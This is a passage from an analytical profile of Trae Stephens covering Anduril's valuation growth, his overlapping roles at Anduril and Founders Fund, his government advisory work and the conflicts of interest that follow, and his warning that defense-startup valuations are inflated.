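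Stephens also wants a human to be accountable for the use of force, which is possible even if a human doesn't approve every shot. A commander can answer for an order, just as for an artillery barrage. But someone has to investigate when things go wrong. At the border, Anduril pointed to the agency that operates its towers, which has no procedure for investigating the deaths as possible surveillance failures. An army might do better because it has military courts and the laws of war, but it would have to keep the records.

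Stephens argues that elected governments, not companies, should set the limits on these weapons. Schwarz doubts that governments can do this independently. She says lawmakers often lack the technical knowledge, so they rely on the expertise of companies that also lobby them and hire former officials. Anduril has published a 7,000-word paper calling for changes in defense policy, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Stephens had concluded at Palantir that a company selling to the government should hire a lobbyist early, and he had advised an incoming administration on defense. Letting governments set the limits is still better than letting each manufacturer choose its own, because voters can remove a government, but the companies have a lot of influence over the rules they say they will follow.

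## Executive chairman, investor and government adviser, 2019 to 2026

A company's chairman leads its board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Many chairmen do little else and come in a few times a year. An executive chairman also has a job in management, though the size of that job varies. Stephens does his part-time. In a 2024 podcast, 20VC's *Trae Stephens @ Founders Fund*, he said he manages "a portion of the business, not the entire business." On the day of the recording he had a pitch meeting for Founders Fund, the podcast, two Anduril meetings and another pitch.

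The founders agreed from the start that Schimpf would run the company, although Stephens formally ranks above him because a board can dismiss a chief executive. Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside Anduril*, reports that Grimm recruited Schimpf by telling him "This is your company" and saying that Luckey, Stephens and Grimm had all signed on to defer to him. Schimpf and Luckey work together on products, and Grimm handles daily operations. Stephens isn't the company's main voice in Washington either. Very roughly, Schimpf, a Democrat, talks to the Democrats and Luckey talks to the Republicans.

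Stephens's influence is clearer in how Anduril sells. He had concluded that Palantir waited too long to hire a lobbyist, and he told 20VC that Anduril hired one in its first week, calling it "probably the most prescient thing we did." He also speaks for the company to investors and the press, which, judging by his public appearances, takes up a good part of his job.

### From $8.4 billion to $61 billion

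The valuations below come from Kowatek's *VC Trae Stephens says he has a bunker (and much more)*, Cooley's *Founders Fund Co-Leads Anduril’s $1.5 Billion Series F* (2024), Fortune (2025) and The Next Web's *Anduril raises $5bn at $61bn valuation, doubling in eleven months*. Garfinkle gives Anduril's 2025 revenue and its projection for 2026. Lazarus's *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout* (2026) reports that revenue grew 110 percent in 2025, which puts 2024 revenue at a little over $1 billion.

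| Date | Valuation | New money raised | Revenue for that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | $8.4 billion | None | About $1 billion |
| August 2024 | $14 billion | $1.5 billion | About $1 billion |
| June 2025 | $30.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| May 2026 | $61 billion | $5 billion | $4.3 billion (projected) |

In each of the last three rounds, investors valued Anduril at 13 to 14 times that year's revenue. Nearly all of the increase in its valuation since August 2024 therefore reflects higher revenue, although Anduril still loses money and investors in 2026 were paying partly for sales it had not yet made. The Next Web suggests that Anduril is now worth more than Lockheed Martin "by some measures," which is hard to reconcile with Garfinkle's figure of $100 billion or more for Lockheed.

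Anduril's largest contract, signed with the Army in March 2026, is worth up to $20 billion over ten years, according to Garfinkle and The Next Web. Lazarus describes it as a $20 billion contract for defense against drones, but that figure is a ceiling, and the Army may buy far less. Spending the full amount evenly would bring Anduril $2 billion a year, nearly as much as its entire revenue in 2025. Schimpf has told employees that Anduril has an "outrageously concentrated business," meaning that it depends on a handful of contracts.

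Anduril is spending heavily in the expectation of more orders. Its factory in Ohio, Stephens's home state, has five million square feet. According to CEOInterviews' *Trae Stephens on venture capital*, he said in 2026 that the factory was already producing the Fury aircraft and would add Barracuda cruise missiles and Roadrunner interceptors later that year. The factory follows from his argument that a country must be able to replace its weapons quickly. But Garfinkle notes that Anduril's factories could take decades to pay off, and if the orders don't come, its shareholders will bear the loss.

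In October 2026 the government took on some of that kind of risk itself. Anduril plans to make submarine components at a shipyard outside Baltimore, and Trump announced that the government will hold a stake of about 40 percent in the yard (Williams, 2026, *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*). This departs from the founders' plan, in which private investors paid for development and the government bought the result. A government that owns part of a supplier also has a reason to keep ordering from it when a rival has a better product.

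Stephens told 20VC that if Anduril shipped something that didn't work, it would deserve to be "crushed by the market," though he doubted that this happens to defense companies. The Altius drone is a fair test of that doubt. Garfinkle describes reports that Altius drones sent to Ukraine crashed, missed targets and struggled against Russian jamming, and that Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them. Anduril says Ukraine still uses them, but Schimpf concedes that the drone, designed for launch from aircraft, did not match Ukraine's needs. Anduril's valuation still doubled in 2026. One poor fit among many products may not justify severe punishment by the market, but Stephens had complained that older contractors escaped punishment for their failures.

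### On both sides of the share sales

Founders Fund is almost certainly Anduril's largest outside shareholder. A mid-2025 estimate was that the firm had invested $1.4 billion for a 17 percent stake worth $5.3 billion, about 3.8 times what it put in. The $1.4 billion figure looks too low, because Founders Fund invested $1 billion in the June 2025 round alone. That would leave only $400 million for all its earlier investments, including its part of the $1.5 billion round it co-led in 2024.

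The Information got a better figure from financial documents. Founders Fund was putting about $624 million into the 2026 round, which would bring its total investment to at least $2.6 billion, so it had invested about $2 billion before that. If the $5.3 billion valuation was right, the firm's stake was worth about 2.7 times its cost by mid-2025, or more if some of the $2 billion was invested after that date.

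The stake has since roughly doubled in value. If the $61 billion includes the $5 billion of new money, as such figures usually do, Anduril was worth $56 billion before the round. A 17.4 percent share of that is $9.7 billion, and the new investment brings it to about $10.4 billion. That is four times the $2.6 billion invested and about 17 percent of the company. This assumes that Founders Fund sold nothing and that new employee shares did not dilute its stake much. Most of the gain is on paper until Anduril goes public or somebody buys the stake.

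Stephens therefore has duties to both sides when Founders Fund buys new Anduril shares. As Anduril's chairman he should want a high price, so that the company sells a smaller stake for the same money, but as a partner at Founders Fund he should want a low one. At a valuation of $30.5 billion, $1 billion bought 3.3 percent of Anduril, but at $25 billion it would have bought 4 percent.

But a high price also raises the reported value of the shares Founders Fund already owns. If an older fund holds those shares and a newer fund buys the new ones, the older fund's results look better while the newer fund pays more, and the two funds may have different outside investors.

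One protection is to let another investor set the price. Sands Capital co-led the August 2024 round, and The Information names Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital as leaders of the 2026 round. The protection was weaker in June 2025, when Founders Fund led the round itself with the largest check in its history. Stephens told Bloomberg Television that investors wanted far more shares than Anduril was selling, according to Private Equity Wire's *Founders Fund leads $2.5bn Anduril funding round as valuation doubles to $30.5bn*. This suggests that Founders Fund did not overpay, but also that Anduril could have charged more, in which case Stephens's firm got a bargain from the company he chairs.

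The partners' own money is another protection, at least for the fund's outside investors. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026) reports that senior management and employees supplied $1.5 billion of the firm's newest growth fund, so they would share in the losses if the fund overpaid. Stephens also says that any one person at the firm can "torpedo" a deal. This veto is a weaker check on investments in Anduril, because his colleagues also profit from its success.

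Stephens gains from Anduril in two ways, through his own shares and through his part of Founders Fund's profits. If Anduril's value rises by $10 billion, a 17 percent stake gains $1.7 billion. Venture capital partners usually keep about a fifth of the profit, so in this case they would divide about $340 million.

Stephens defends having two jobs by saying that each improves the other. He told 20VC that what he learned at Palantir stayed useful for about three years at Founders Fund, and that working at Anduril keeps him up to date on what companies use. This is a good reason for an investor to work in a company, but it doesn't settle who should approve the share sales.

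### Advising the government

While Anduril was still a small company, Stephens helped write *Software Is Never Done* (2019), a study by the Defense Innovation Board. The board is a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, chaired at the time by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Congress had asked for the study because the Pentagon was still buying software much as it bought ships.

Budgets caused part of the trouble. The department pays for development, purchase and maintenance from separate accounts, which makes sense for a ship. With software, the same programmer may fix a fault in the morning and add a feature in the afternoon, so officials must decide which account pays for each task. The study recommended a single type of funding for software, a separate and faster route for buying it, and judging programs by how quickly working code reaches users. In December 2019, Congress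 ordered the department to create such a buying route, and the department opened it the following year.

These changes suited Anduril, which constantly updates the software it sells. But the study also called for the armed forces to employ more programmers of their own and to get access to the source code of software written specially for them, and a company like Anduril has less reason to want either.

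Stephens later served on the Commission on Software-Defined Warfare at the Atlantic Council, a private think tank. In its final report, published in March 2025, the commission recommended that the Pentagon treat commercial software as the default, which is close to what Stephens had argued since his time at Palantir.

By then Stephens had also advised Trump directly for a second time. On November 14, 2024, nine days after the election, he met Trump and members of his inner circle to discuss how to transform the military, according to unnamed people familiar with the meeting cited in *Anduril’s chair consulted with Trump on revamping US military* (Giles, Vance and Manson, 2024). Stephens, who had been one of many people on a transition team in 2016, was now chairman of a $14 billion weapons company.

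Press reports in late 2024 named Stephens as a candidate for deputy secretary of defense, the official who runs the department day to day and has a large say in its budget. Trump instead chose Stephen Feinberg, co-founder of the investment firm Cerberus Capital Management. The reports were plausible because Stephens had told 20VC earlier that year that he was "deeply committed" to returning to civil service, perhaps in five, ten or fifteen years.

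### Conflicts of interest

Stephens advises the government on how to buy weapons, and he owns part of a company that sells them. The ethics rules treat this differently depending on the post.

A federal criminal law forbids officials from working on particular matters that affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. As deputy secretary, Stephens would have had to leave Anduril and Founders Fund. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which reviews nominees, has also long expected them to sell their shares in defense contractors. Officials who sell for this reason can usually postpone the tax on their gains, but Stephens would have given up any later rise in Anduril's value. The company's valuation has more than quadrupled since the reports.

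Federal conflict-of-interest law is normally looser for part-time members of government advisory boards. They can often advise on broad policy that affects a whole industry, but not on a contract for their own company. A study of how the entire department buys software probably counts as broad policy. The law does not cover members of a think tank's commission or private citizens talking to a president-elect. So no federal conflict-of-interest law barred the November 2024 meeting, where Stephens probably had a better chance to influence policy than he did on the advisory board.

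Critics have since pointed to benefits for Anduril. *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (The Intercept, July 2025) argued that the tax and spending law Trump had just signed in effect gave the company a monopoly on new border surveillance towers. The law gave US Customs and Border Protection about $6 billion for border technology, but the agency could spend it only on towers it had tested and accepted as autonomous. According to the article, only Anduril's towers met this condition.

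A reasonable case for the condition is that the Border Patrol has too few agents to watch every screen, and a tower that can pick out people by itself should need less watching. The law doesn't name Anduril, and a rival can qualify by passing the agency's test. But a rule that only one company meets when it takes effect gives that company a head start, and the money may be gone by the time rivals qualify. The law's wording alone doesn't show that Stephens or anyone else at Anduril asked for the condition.

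The company has other ties to the administration. Giles and colleagues note that Vice President JD Vance invested in Anduril's first venture round while working at the investment firm Revolution. In the fall of 2026, the Pentagon put Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich in charge of Project Meridian. *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the 120-day project will identify the weapons and battlefields of the future. Luckey knows the subject well, but his company makes many of the weapons he is likely to recommend.

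These ties matter more because of how Stephens answered a different criticism. When 20VC's host asked how Anduril decides whom to sell to, he called the question naive, because the US government controls arms exports. He gave the example of the Stinger missiles that the United States sent to Afghan fighters in the 1980s. He thought it was not the manufacturer's place to refuse because of a theory about the next 20 years, and that citizens who disagreed could vote or lobby Congress. His argument assumes that the government decides independently, so it is weaker when the manufacturer influences the decision.

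Older contractors have been lobbying for much longer than Anduril. Steve Blank, who teaches defense innovation at Stanford, told Garfinkle that "Congress is coin-operated," and that if Anduril fails, it will be because its rivals out-lobbied it. A newcomer that didn't seek influence in Washington would probably leave that influence to its rivals. That explains why Anduril lobbies, but it doesn't justify exempting its founders from disclosure rules.

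### Good quests and other companies

In the essay "Choose Good Quests," Stephens and Markie Wagner, a founder whose company Founders Fund had backed, argue that experienced entrepreneurs should take on hard problems that would improve the future. He told 20VC that too many of them choose something easy that is sure to make money, and compared this to George Clooney selling tequila. He said a founder with several successes should be ashamed to start another simple business software company, although he admitted that the field has some great companies. He also refuses to make what he calls vice investments, in companies that profit from addiction or loneliness.

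He has helped start three more companies, all with support from Founders Fund. Varda Space Industries (2020) manufactures materials in orbit, where the near absence of gravity changes how crystals form, and returns them to Earth in capsules. Gabriele credits Varda, like Anduril, to the firm's practice of starting companies itself, known as incubation. Sol (2021) makes a $350 headset for reading books. It is hard to call the headset a great quest, but it passes his test on addiction because it only displays books. Valinor (2024) builds products for government customers, including a mobile field hospital and a charging station for drones. It also belongs to Anduril's partner program for Lattice, so Stephens again has an interest in both companies.

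### The warning about defense startups

In June 2026, a month after Anduril's latest round, Stephens told Lazarus that the prices of other defense startups were "completely disconnected from reality." He said almost every mid-stage company was trading at 50, 100 or 200 times its revenue, while the established industry traded at 2 to 2.5 times. In his view, investors were pricing the field as if it would produce 20 Andurils, but he expected only "a couple of new credible players."

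Suppose a startup has $20 million in revenue and investors value it at 100 times that, or $2 billion. If growth stalls and a large contractor offers to buy it at the industry's multiple of 2.5 times revenue, the startup is worth $50 million, and investors who bought at the top lose up to 97.5 percent. At that multiple, it would need $800 million in revenue, 40 times what it has, to justify the $2 billion valuation. Stephens thinks most founders will refuse to sell for less than their last valuation, because "there's too much ego," and will keep going until the company fails.

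His own company, Anduril, is expensive by the same measure. Its $61 billion valuation is about 28 times its 2025 revenue, or 14 times the revenue it projects for 2026. To justify that valuation at 2.5 times revenue, it would need more than $24 billion in revenue a year. It would pass that in 2029 if revenue kept doubling, but few companies of this size keep doubling for so long. Stephens argued in 2024 that Anduril deserves a higher multiple than Lockheed because it grows faster and has higher margins. Anduril is growing quickly, but its higher margins on each sale have not yet made it profitable.

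He also has a financial interest in lower valuations for other defense startups. Anduril competes with them for engineers, contracts and investors' money, and it has bought smaller companies such as Area-I and Blue Force, so lower valuations would make its next acquisitions cheaper. Founders Fund would get better terms on new investments, though it could lose money on defense startups it has already backed.

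He had already made this argument on 20VC two years earlier, saying that the most competitive deals are the worst ones because everybody agrees on them and pays too much. He also said that there would not be a hundred SpaceXs, and probably not even two. He has become more positive about the government as a customer. In 2018 he complained about how officials think, but he told Lazarus that the government had "learned a lot in the last 10 years." He cited its use of Other Transaction Authority agreements and the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies important to defense and was seeking more than $20 billion for 2027.
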